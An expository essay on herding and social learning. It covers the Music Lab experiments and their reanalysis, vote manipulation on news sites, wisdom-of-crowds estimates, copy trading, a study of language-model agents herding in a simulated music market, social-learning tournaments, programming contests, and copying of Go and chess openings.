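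Experts who care about their reputations may back whatever already looks likely, which makes it harder to decide whether to consult them separately or together. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2019), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, modelled a decision-maker who can let such experts exchange information before they advise her. Letting them confer improved their advice when one answer already seemed much more likely than the other, but made it worse when both seemed about equally likely.

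## Popularity counts and copying on online platforms, since 2006

A music chart or a download counter shows people what others chose but not why. If a popular song goes on selling, it may be good, or people may be buying it because others did. A single chart can't show which is true, because each market has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market many times.

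### The Music Lab experiment

Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by obscure bands to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. The researchers had excluded bands that toured widely, and neither a student radio DJ nor the music editor of the teenagers' site recognised any of the remaining bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it for free.

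About 1,400 participants, a fifth of the total, chose independently and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds" at random, with about 700 people in each, and also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero.

No song was objectively the right choice, so the researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. By this measure, a herd goes wrong when it makes a song more popular than others that people choosing alone would have preferred.

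In the first of two versions of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, participants who saw download counts also saw the songs in a list with the most downloaded at the top.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every song has the same share of downloads and close to one when a single song has nearly all of them. The coefficient is 0.25 for four songs with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and 0.45 if the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

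The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference between its shares in each pair of worlds. A song with shares of 1%, 3% and 5% in three worlds would score 2.7 percentage points. They then averaged the scores of all the songs. Because some variation would arise by chance, they also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves.

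In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. Each song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. However, the experiments also differed in page layout and in who took part. In the first, 36% of participants were female, compared with 74% in the second.

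The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggested that this unpredictability is why experts often fail to predict hits. A talent scout might know exactly what listeners like and still be unable to predict which of several good songs will happen to get an early lead.

The counts seem to have mainly affected which songs people listened to. The median participant listened to only one song and downloaded none. In the first experiment, people who saw no counts downloaded 29% of the songs they heard, and people who saw counts downloaded 30%. In the second, the figures were 39% and 40%. Seeing the counts therefore made people hardly more willing to download a song they had heard, although these totals could hide a stronger effect on particular songs. For people with little patience for trying 48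 unknown songs, starting with the popular ones is a sensible way to search.

### Whether a false lead lasts

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity could become real. After a start-up period, they inverted the popularity ranking in two worlds. The most downloaded song swapped its download count and place in the list with the least downloaded, the second with the second from last, and so on. For most songs the false popularity became partly self-fulfilling, but the songs with the greatest appeal eventually recovered.

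van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argued that such recoveries are normal. An inferior option can hold its lead only if newcomers choose it at least as often, proportionally, as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by accident 95% of the first group choose it. If the next group, of the same size, goes halfway between its own taste and the crowd's, 55% of its members choose A. The overall share is then 75%, so only 45% of the third group choose A, and the share goes on falling towards 15%. People in this example are strongly influenced at every step, yet the mistake still disappears.

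Van de Rijt went back to the upside-down chart to see whether this had happened. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all of them the better song gained ground afterwards. In the most extreme pair, later participants downloaded the better song 75 times and the worse one 74 times in one world, and 99 and 58 times in the other. A false count could thus bring a song extra downloads, but not enough to keep its lead.

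He also split the downloads in each of the original Music Lab worlds into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the independent group's ranking. The table shows the average rank correlations. The last column shows the correlation for a sample of later downloads by people who saw no counts, which is roughly the highest correlation to expect in any world.

| | Earlier half | Later half | Later half, no counts |
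|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs in order of popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Van de Rijt says the correction was nearly complete by the end, which fits the first experiment better than the second.

Van de Rijt's results are compatible with those of Salganik and colleagues because they measured different things. A song can get 3% of downloads in one world and 9% in another while coming first in both. Van de Rijt accepts that counts exaggerate differences in popularity and make their size hard to predict, but he denies that counts alone usually keep a worse option ahead of a better one. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, also reports an experiment showing that social influence need not make markets unpredictable.

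Other experiments that van de Rijt reanalysed showed weak effects too. People were willing to sign a petition 67% of the time when it appeared to have more than a million signatures and 62% when it appeared to have fewer than a hundred. In a wine tasting, four fake ratings placed a wine tainted with vinegar above an untainted one, but only 17% of the tasters who saw them agreed.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the process would end, so van de Rijt ran a longer one online with 5,068 people. Participants answered seven questions, such as which of two wallpapers or pieces of music they preferred. Between 31% and 41% of people who saw no counts chose the less popular answer. He then gave that answer an artificial lead, with more than 100 fictitious earlier choices against fewer than ten for its rival. About half of the first 100 people chose it. Later participants saw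 a smaller lead and chose it less often, and on all seven questions the answer preferred by people who saw no counts ended up ahead.

False leads lasted in two of the seven questions when people could see only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the newcomer had no alternative, so the computer recorded it automatically. People may therefore keep choosing a worse product because they never see a better one, even if they are little inclined to follow a crowd.

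The effect of social influence depends on its form as well as its strength. In van de Rijt's example, people respond to the size of the majority, so a shrinking lead attracts fewer followers. People might instead respond only to which option is ahead, for example if a shop labelled one product its bestseller. If 40% of customers would choose product A without the label and the label adds 5 percentage points, A gets 45% of new customers and eventually loses its lead. If the label adds 15 points, A gets 55% and can stay ahead indefinitely. The closer two products are in quality, the less influence it takes to keep the worse one ahead.

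### One early vote

An early lead can be as small as a single vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some of the 101,281 comments in the experiment an artificial upvote or downvote. Because these votes did not depend on the comments' merit, any later difference between the groups came from the vote itself.

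An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment too, and raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of readers would normally have upvoted a comment, 6.6% would after an artificial upvote.

Downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added downvotes of their own, but others upvoted the comment to correct what they saw as an unfair score, and the two responses cancelled out. MIT News quotes Duncan Watts, one of Music Lab's creators, who wondered whether the asymmetry arose because people on that site were generally friendly. The effect of upvotes appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or information technology.

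An artificial vote could also raise scores by attracting readers who tend to vote up, without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers tested this by following the same users across many comments. In a summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) says they found little sign that the artificial votes attracted a different kind of voter, but more of the voters' votes were positive. That suggests a change in people's opinions, or at least in the opinions they were willing to express.

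Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar experiment on Reddit, a large discussion site. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger used a program that found the newest post every two minutes and randomly voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. They checked the scores of 93,019 posts four days later and found that a single vote had a large effect.

### Estimates that move together

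The experiments with songs and comments can't show whether better judges follow the crowd less, because those are largely matters of taste, but numerical estimates can be checked against the truth. In a 2011 experiment, *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that people's estimates became less diverse when they learned what others had estimated.

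Losing diversity can make a group look more accurate without improving its average. Suppose five people estimate a quantity as 60, 80, 110, 130 and 150. Their average is 106. If each then moves halfway towards the average, the estimates become 83, 93, 108, 118 and 128, and the average is still 106. If the true value is 100, the typical (root mean square) individual error falls from 33 to 17, although the group has gained no new information.

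Convergence can also leave the true value outside the range of estimates. If the true value in the example is 140, it falls within the range of the first set but outside that of the second. Someone who saw only the second set might take its narrow range as a sign that the group was surer of its answer.

Researchers disagree about whether social influence makes crowds less accurate overall. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes the view that seeing other people's answers can help to ground a person's own. Both views can be true, since a person whose guess would have been off by a factor of a hundred may benefit from seeing any sensible figure. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* suggests that the outcome depends partly on how the estimates are spread before people see each other's answers.

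Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose treating people's reluctance to change their minds as a clue to how much they know. A person with good evidence has reason to change an estimate less than someone who is guessing, so the estimates that hardly change may deserve more weight. This would work badly in a group whose most stubborn members are merely overconfident.

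*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* found that seeing other people's forecasts on Estimize, a site for forecasting company earnings, made individual forecasts more accurate but the average forecast less accurate. The researchers tracked which pages users opened before making a forecast, and found that users who had viewed more public information gave less weight to their own information. Users with little evidence of their own may look at more pages, so tracking alone could not show that viewing was the cause, and the researchers also ran experiments. Because of the results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015.

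Hiding the forecasts also makes a user's record a better measure of skill. If forecasts are visible, someone who knows nothing about a company can publish the average of everyone else's. Over time she would rise to the top of an accuracy ranking, and her forecasts would be closer to most other people's than theirs were to one another. Researchers who measured skill by rank would find that the best forecaster agreed most with everyone else. They would be right to conclude that she had copied, but wrong to conclude that she was good at forecasting earnings.

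### Copying traders and lenders

On copy-trading websites, users can see how much money other traders have made and have their accounts automatically repeat a chosen trader's deals. High returns over a short period often reflect risk more than skill. Suppose 1,000 traders have no skill at all. Half gain or lose 1% each week with equal probability, and half gain or lose 10%. After four weeks, about 31 of the bolder traders will have gained every week and be up 46%, while no cautious trader will be up more than about 4%. Anyone who copies the leaders will take large risks with no expected gain.

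In *Copy Trading* (2020), Jose Apesteguia, Jörg Oechssler and Simon Weidenholzer report a laboratory experiment in which participants took more risk when they learned how successful others had been, and still more when they could copy others directly. People who cluster around top performers may therefore be copying luck, even when they are all trying to find the most skilled person.

Followers seem to have behaved more thoughtfully on Prosper, an American website where many people each fund part of a loan. Juanjuan Zhang and Peng Liu found in *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (2012) that loan requests that had already attracted money tended to attract more. The effect was stronger for borrowers with obvious weaknesses, such as a poor credit grade, and weaker for those with obvious strengths, such as a friend's endorsement.

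We would expect this pattern if lenders ask why others have lent. When many people back a borrower with a poor credit grade, they may know something reassuring, since the grade can't be their reason. Good references, however, may fully explain why a borrower has many backers, and later lenders can already see those references for themselves. Someone who simply followed the crowd would respond the same way in both cases. *Revealed Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), a later study by Jiayu Yao, Mingfeng Lin and D. J. Wu, reports that bids predict the quality of loans, which suggests that the crowd's choices also contain real information about borrowers.

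### Thirteen language models in the music market

Software now makes recommendations too, and one program's choices can influence the next. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reran Music Lab with 13 language models in place of people. They used 48 newly generated songs, so that none could have been in the models' training data, and gave the models titles and lyrics but no sound.

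Each model simulated 12,960 participants, or agents, with different ages, nationalities and musical tastes. An agent read the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For every model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw running counts beside titles in random order, which the researchers call weak influence. In eight more worlds of the same size, the agents saw the counts with the titles in order of popularity, which the researchers call strong influence.

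The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a world departed from independent judgment. They multiplied each song's share of recommendations in that world by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and the song's share among agents who chose alone, then summed the results over all songs. The sum is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. If two songs each get half the recommendations when agents choose alone, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37.

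All 13 models herded in both conditions. On average, they departed from independent judgment about nine times as far as people in Music Lab did under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, OpenAI's GPT-5 departed about as far as people did, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as far.

Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less. They measured capability with an index that combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning and other tasks. The rank correlation between a model's score on the index and its departure from independent judgment was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The second correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

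The next table gives results for some of the models under strong influence. The third column shows how closely songs' shares matched their shares among agents who chose alone. The fourth shows how closely the later agents' choices matched those of the first 30 agents in their world.

| | Capability score | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation with first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
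| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People in Music Lab | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |

In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the chart, and the songs' own appeal hardly mattered. Among people, the first 30 had much less influence when the songs were in random order. The correlation between their choices and later ones was then only 0.32, while the correlation between popularity and quality was 0.74.

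The capability scores don't measure skill at judging songs. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average score of 32, compared with 11 for the other eight models. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models that scored 19, but GPT-5 nano's worlds differed much more from its independent choices. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effects of reasoning, size and training, which varied together.

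It is also unclear whether less herding was better. Agents were told in their prompt that they would decide what to recommend to other people, and earlier recommendations are reasonable evidence of what other people like. A person downloading a song for herself has less reason to care what others like.

When agents chose alone, however, the more capable reasoning models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than the other models did, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.53 against 0.40. Under strong influence, their recommendations were less concentrated than the others', at 0.72 against 0.84. Herding cannot explain the concentration among agents choosing alone, because they had nobody to follow. Agents running on the same model shared its preferences, despite the different tastes the researchers had assigned them.

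The models' herds were also less likely than the human herds to correct themselves. When Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's method to the models, some worlds moved closer to independent judgment over time and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The stronger models herded less but showed the same pattern, perhaps partly because a population that stays close to independent judgment has little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues note that the models' herds might have corrected themselves over a longer run.

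The comparison with people is only approximate, because people heard music and could play as many songs as they liked, whereas agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. When the researchers let agents pick 12, the average departure under strong influence fell by more than a third, from 1.19 to 0.75. People also favoured songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, which most of the models did not. Some of the apparent human herding in the ordered list may therefore have been reluctance to scroll. If so, the comparison understates how much more the models follow others. Measuring the difference properly would require giving people the same lyrics and instructions.

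Each world also contained copies of a single model, and Hashemi and colleagues did not test whether mixing models or adding people would make wrong herds easier to break. They did not reward agents for accuracy or for agreeing, either. They expect newer models to be less easily influenced on simple tasks like this one, but think herding could increase on harder tasks, or where agents can argue with one another and gain by conforming.

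## Tournaments that tested when copying pays, since 2010

Biologists and anthropologists study copying to find out how natural selection produced a species that learns so much from others. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that it is not enough to say that copying saves the effort and danger of trial and error.

He imagined an animal, the snerdwump, that can behave in two ways, only one of which suits its environment. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 20 and the wrong one nothing. Each generation there is a 20% chance of an upheaval, after which both behaviours are equally likely to be right. A snerdwump can give up 5 to find out which is right, or give up nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation.

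A snerdwump that finds out for itself always ends up with 15. The first few to copy do better, averaging 18. Everyone they might copy was right a generation ago, so they get 20 if there has been no upheaval since and an average of 10 if there has. But as copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. If a share q of the population copies, the average payoff from copying is 10 + 8(1 − q)/(1 − 0.8q).

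| Share who copy | Payoff from copying | Payoff from finding out | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 18.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| 75% | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 12.9 | 15.0 | 13.1 |

Animals with higher payoffs leave more offspring, so copying spreads until three-quarters of the population copies. By then everyone's payoff is 15, the same as before copying existed, a result known as Rogers's paradox. The population would be better off if only about half copied, but at that point any individual still gains by copying.

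Economists call this free-riding, because others use what an explorer finds without doing any of the exploring. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, people explored less in groups in some experiments, but the evidence is mixed.

Rogers pointed out that the snerdwumps in his model don't prefer successful individuals when they copy, don't improve what they copy, and don't consider how good their information is before deciding whether to copy. Changing any of these assumptions might make copying useful to the whole population. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes one such change, from a 2007 model by Enquist and colleagues. A "critical" learner copies first, tests the result, and learns for itself only if the copy fails. If all snerdwumps did this and testing were free, only 10% of them would lose 5 from their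 payoff by learning for themselves, and the average payoff would be 19.5. *Model 19*, an online tutorial, notes that critical learners outcompete both those who only copy and those who never copy.

### The 2010 tournament

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a tournament that offered €10,000 for the best set of rules about when to copy. Most of the 104 entries came from academics, but two pupils at a London school came tenth.

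Each simulation had 100 possible behaviours and 100 agents, simple programs that each followed one of the entries. Most behaviours had low payoffs, a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent could exploit a behaviour it knew and collect the payoff. It could instead innovate, which revealed a random new behaviour and its payoff, or observe, which revealed (with some errors) the behaviour another agent was exploiting and its payoff. Innovating and observing each took one round. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring that followed the same entry. An entry's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation.

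Copying did better than the organisers expected. Entries that learned mainly by observing scored higher, and the winner, discountmachine, hardly ever innovated. Two graduate students at Queen's University in Canada wrote it, according to CORDIS's *Copycat is best strategy of all bar none*. When the researchers changed discountmachine so that it learned only by innovating, it came last of the ten finalists.

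Agents earned nothing while they were learning, so the best entries spent few rounds learning, mostly just after their payoffs had fallen, a sign that the environment had changed. Discountmachine also gave less weight to older information. Suppose that ten rounds ago a behaviour paid 30, the average behaviour pays 5, and each payoff has a 5% chance of changing in any round. There is a 60% chance that the behaviour's payoff has not changed, so its expected payoff is now about 20. After 30 rounds instead of ten, it would be about 10. The top two entries both made this calculation.

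Random copying worked because the copied agents had already chosen the best behaviour they knew. If behaviours yield 10 on average, an agent that innovates can expect to get 10. An agent that knows three behaviours will use the best of them, which yields about 18 on average with payoffs like those in the tournament. An agent that copies it benefits from its search, even without seeing what it earned. In simulations where agents did not select their best behaviour, copying did badly.

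### Rules that favoured copying

Copying succeeded partly because of the rules of the game. Innovation produced a random behaviour, so no agent could be good at inventing. A behaviour's payoff also didn't depend on how many agents used it, unlike the payoff from a share or a pick in a betting pool.

Discountmachine also depended on others to find new behaviours. Some came from copying errors, which occasionally gave an observer a random behaviour instead of the one it had watched. Without these errors, populations containing only pure copiers could not keep their payoffs high, though Discountmachine still won against entries that innovated. The entries that did best in the tournament tended to have the lowest average payoffs when they had a population to themselves. As in Rogers's model, copiers could take over a population and leave it worse off.

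Carr, Raboin and colleagues (2012), in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game*, describe a population that fails to adapt because nobody innovates. Everyone uses a behaviour with a payoff of 9. When that payoff drops to 1 and another behaviour's rises to 8, nobody discovers the better one. The researchers also computed a strategy that does nearly as well as possible when everyone else uses it too. It exploits most of the time but switches quickly to innovating after a large change. Discountmachine could rely on copying at such moments because other agents were innovating.

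Average payoffs depended on how well agents copied as well as how much. More copying was weakly correlated with higher payoffs in populations of the ten finalists (0.16), but strongly correlated with lower payoffs in populations of weak entries (−0.71).

Copying also produced clustering, even though the agents had no preference for conformity. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) found in a follow-up, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, that populations that copied heavily knew more behaviours but used fewer of them.

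A second tournament, with 51 entries, let agents spend rounds improving a behaviour they already knew, and any agent that copied the behaviour got the improved version. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports that all agents benefited from living among improved behaviours, but those that made the improvements were usually worse off for doing so. Populations soon settled on very few behaviours.

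An agent that copied once and never learned again did worse than sophisticated improvers when most behaviours were still crude, but better when most were already highly improved. The winning entry, by the same pair who had written discountmachine, stopped improving behaviours when it estimated that those around it were already good. Where the common options are excellent, a beginner who copies almost anyone may therefore do as well as an expert.

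### Programming contests

Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran online programming contests in which people could choose whom to copy and invent clever solutions, neither of which the agents in the first tournament could do. Contestants had a week to write a program for a puzzle too large to solve exactly. A computer scored each entry, and anyone could then see its code, score and author, and submit a modified version. Prizes were T-shirts or similarly small items, so people competed mainly for reputation.

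*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests. It measured the similarity of two programs as twice the number of lines they shared divided by the total number of lines in both, so two 100-line programs with 90 lines in common score 0.9. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 against the program leading at the time, and at least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries.

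The shared lines were clearly a result of herding, because good programmers working separately would hardly ever write the same ones. They choose their own variable names, so even programs that do the same job look different. In the later contests, contestants could not see one another's code for the first two days, and during that time their programs had little in common.

Only about 6% of entries took the lead. Small changes to the leading program ("tweaks") outnumbered radically different programs ("leaps") by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to 1 among those that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But successful leaps improved the score about 11 times as much as successful tweaks on average, so each attempted leap contributed more to progress than each attempted tweak. This doesn't show that contestants should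 have leapt more often, because a new program probably takes much longer to write than a tweak, and a few enormous gains may account for much of the average.

Programs became less diverse as each contest went on, because people kept copying the program with the best score. Miu and colleagues warn that a group can settle on an inferior approach this way, since people may neglect a promising new idea if it does not take the lead immediately.

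### What the best contestants did

*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) compared contestants who took the lead at least once, 22% of the total, with those who never did. Those who led copied the leading program more on average, but their entries also varied more in how closely they followed it. Contestants who submitted only near-copies or only very different programs rarely led.

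Miu and colleagues estimated the effects of average similarity and variety separately. A contestant's odds of ever taking the lead were about 1.4 times as high if their average similarity to the leading program was 0.1 higher, and about 1.5 times as high if the gap between their most and least similar entries was 0.1 wider.

Persistence may explain part of this. Contestants who took the lead submitted ten times as many entries on average, which gave them more chances to lead and more room to vary. If every entry had a 6% chance of taking the lead, someone who submitted ten would lead at least once 46% of the time. The estimates did not adjust for the number of entries. A second analysis, which predicted contestants' average scores relative to the leader, had similar results. Those averages do not automatically rise with the number of entries, but a near-copy of the leading program will naturally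 score close to it.

Contestants mostly showed success bias, copying options that had won. They also seem to have shown prestige bias, copying options used by top performers. Later programs resembled the entries of past leaders, even those who had led in a different contest, more than those entries' scores would predict. Some of this resemblance may be indirect, because past leaders tended to stay close to the current leading program, and anyone else who copied that program would end up with code like theirs. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) looked for prestige bias among chess players.

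### Copying as a skill

In the cascade models, a person either follows the crowd or acts on her own signal, so someone with better signals should copy less. A programmer can do both by copying 95% of the leading program and putting all her ability into the other 5%. Skill then affects what she adds, and a skilled programmer may copy more than a weak one who insists on writing everything himself. Miu and colleagues found that some poor performers did insist on writing everything themselves.

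Skill can also affect when and whom people copy. *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* says that an efficient strategy should specify when to pay attention to others, whom to imitate and what information to use. In Alevy and colleagues' study, for example, professional traders were better than students at judging whom to follow. People may acquire this ability through practice. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* proposes that people learn whom to copy much as they learn other things, by noticing what brings rewards.

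*Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would maximize their earnings. In a 100-question quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of the 225 participants never copied an answer and only 19 copied on more than half the questions. Participants who copied more scored higher when they had information about others' success or prestige. Without it, there was no strong evidence that copying helped, so the benefit of copying seems to depend on being able to tell whom to copy.

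Copying the best solution is easier in a programming contest than in most of life, because a contestant knows at once that the leading program is better than her own. According to *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, copying the solution with the highest payoff works well when payoffs are immediate and accurate, but leads to slower improvement when they are noisy or delayed. An investor who copies last year's best fund, for example, may be copying luck, as users of copy-trading sites often do.

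Studies that measure only how similar top performers are to everyone else will miss this kind of skill. For example, two contestants can each submit a program that shares 95% of its lines with the leader's. One may have only renamed some variables, while the other may have added a few lines that take first place and that everyone else copies the next day.

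## Opening moves in professional Go and chess, since 2014

Chess and Go players can look up what earlier competitors did and how well it worked, much as the MathWorks programmers could. Published records give every move of a game in order, along with the date, players and result, so researchers can see which move a player chose and what others had recently chosen.

The opening, meaning the first few moves, is the most useful part of a game record for studying imitation. Thousands of players face the same position every year, and many study it beforehand. Several moves are often about equally good, which leaves room for habit and fashion. Later positions rarely recur, so players have little to copy and researchers have little to compare.

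### Choosing the first move in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Black goes first. Professionals nearly always start near a corner, usually on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both nearby edges, or on the 3-4 point, which is on the third line from one edge and the fourth from the other.

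Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014), in *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, analysed 31,137 professional Go games from 1956 to 2009. The 4-4 opening reached 78% of games in 1977, declined, and then reached 82% in 1996. They trace its rise to Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese professional who began using it in a new way in 1968. Over the next five years he won 64% of his games, while Black players in general won 61.5%. He played the 4-4 in all but six of his 520 recorded games as Black.

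In the late 1960s, White answered Black's 4-4 opening with a 3-4 stone in a neighbouring corner nearly 80% of the time. By 1977 White did so only about 30% of the time, because players had found replies that won more often. The 4-4 then began winning less often than the alternative, and Black players used it less.

To separate copying from experience, Beheim and colleagues used a player's own record and everyone else's over the previous two years to estimate the chance that she would open with the 4-4. Both records included how often people had played the move and how often they had won with it. An average player chose the 4-4 about 53% of the time if half of all recent games had begun with it, and 59% of the time if 60% had. Her own recent use of the move had almost the same effect. Popularity mattered more when the 4-4 was also winning more often than the 3-4.

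These players seem to have chosen the move partly because it was popular, since the estimates control for its results. But its popularity could also reflect something everyone had read, such as a new analysis in a book. The records also cannot show whether players copied winning moves or the people who won.

Players differed widely in how closely they followed popular opening moves. Lee Sedol, a South Korean world champion, followed them unusually closely, while Takemiya almost ignored them. Professionals aged 14 to 18 followed popularity most and their own experience least. The influence of experience then grew until about age 27.

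Beheim and colleagues write that players who won more often were less sensitive to popularity. However, the estimated difference (−0.10) is much smaller than its standard error (0.71), so it is not reliable evidence that better professionals copied less.

### Copying last year's chess games

Lappo and colleagues used a stricter standard for conformity in chess. They analysed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated at least 2000. A strong intermediate player is rated about 1500, and a grandmaster needs 2500.

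The analysis starts with a null model in which each player picks a random game from last year and repeats its move. Suppose players chose move A in 700 of the 1,000 games that reached a certain position last year. The model predicts that about 70% will choose A this year. Players in the model give no extra weight to popular, successful or prestigious moves, so the shares change only by chance.

The full model gives each move a weight. If B has a weight of 1.2 and A has a weight of 1, B's 300 games count as 360, and its expected share rises from 30% to 360/1,060, or 34%. The weight is

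f × exp(a × everyone's results + b × top 50's results + c × top 50's use)

where f depends on the move's share of games last year. The results are averages for people who played the move, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The top 50 are the players with the highest ratings that year. If f falls as a move becomes more common, players are anti-conformist. A positive a indicates success bias, and Lappo and colleagues treat a positive b or c as a sign of prestige bias.

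They fitted the model to three positions. In the Queen's Pawn opening, White begins by moving the pawn in front of the queen two squares. Black usually replies with the matching pawn move or by bringing out a knight. Over more than a million games, each reply tended to become more popular when it was rare and less popular when it was common. The effect was small, at most about 1.9 percentage points a year. Neither general results nor the top 50 players seemed to affect the choice between them.

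Stable tastes could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40% of players always reply with the pawn and 60% with the knight. If the pawn players happen to play more games one year, the pawn's share might reach 43%. The null model predicts that it would stay there, but it would probably fall back towards 40%. This would look as if players were avoiding a popular move, although nobody had paid attention to its popularity. The model doesn't include individual players' habits, so it can't rule this out.

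In the Caro–Kann opening, White can exchange a pair of pawns on the third move. This exchange became less common, and its decline followed its results, which fits success bias. Computer analysis also favours pushing White's pawn past Black's instead.

In the Najdorf, a popular line of the Sicilian Defence, White can push the edge pawn one square to h3 on move six. The move's popularity grew both when it was rare and when it was common. Lappo and colleagues attribute this rise to prestige bias, the tendency to copy prestigious players, but their evidence is how well the top 50 players did with the move, rather than how often they played it. Other players may have copied the move because it was successful.

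Some players may have copied neither. Chess programs, known as engines, rate such pawn pushes highly, and leading players often have teams who study the engines' suggestions. The records don't show whether a player saw h3 win at a famous tournament and simply copied it, saw it win and then analysed it at home, or missed the tournament and found the move with an engine.

For many moves, the researchers found no significant success bias. An opening's results are weak evidence of its quality because they also depend on how well the player handles the rest of the game. Copying a champion's opening move is therefore not much help to a player who can't find good moves afterwards.

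Players also seem to draw on only some of the previous year's games, because shares varied more from year to year than they would if players drew on all of them. The model produces about the same variation if players sample 22% of games in the Queen's Pawn position, 30% in the Caro–Kann and 45% in the Najdorf. The higher percentage for the Najdorf seems plausible, since a Najdorf specialist has far fewer games to follow, but nobody observed which games players studied.

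### Why a popular line can hurt

Chess players have a practical reason to avoid common openings, since their opponents will have prepared for them. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) describes an experiment in which chess players did better on positions from openings they specialised in than on positions from other openings. The difference was equivalent to about 200 rating points, an advantage with which a player would win about 76% of games.

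Suppose White scores 55% with line A and 53% with line B against an unprepared opponent, and 5 points less with either line against a prepared one. Suppose also that the chance of meeting a prepared opponent equals the line's share of games. If 80% of players choose A, it scores 51% on average and B scores 52%, so B is the better choice even though it is the weaker line. The two are equally good when 70% choose A. Players gain by switching to B above that level and to A below it, even if they have no taste for being different.

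Popularity doesn't always have this effect. After the first moves of the Sicilian Defence, an overwhelming majority of White players have brought out the same knight for decades. If one move is clearly best, it may still be better than the alternatives even when the opponent has prepared for it.

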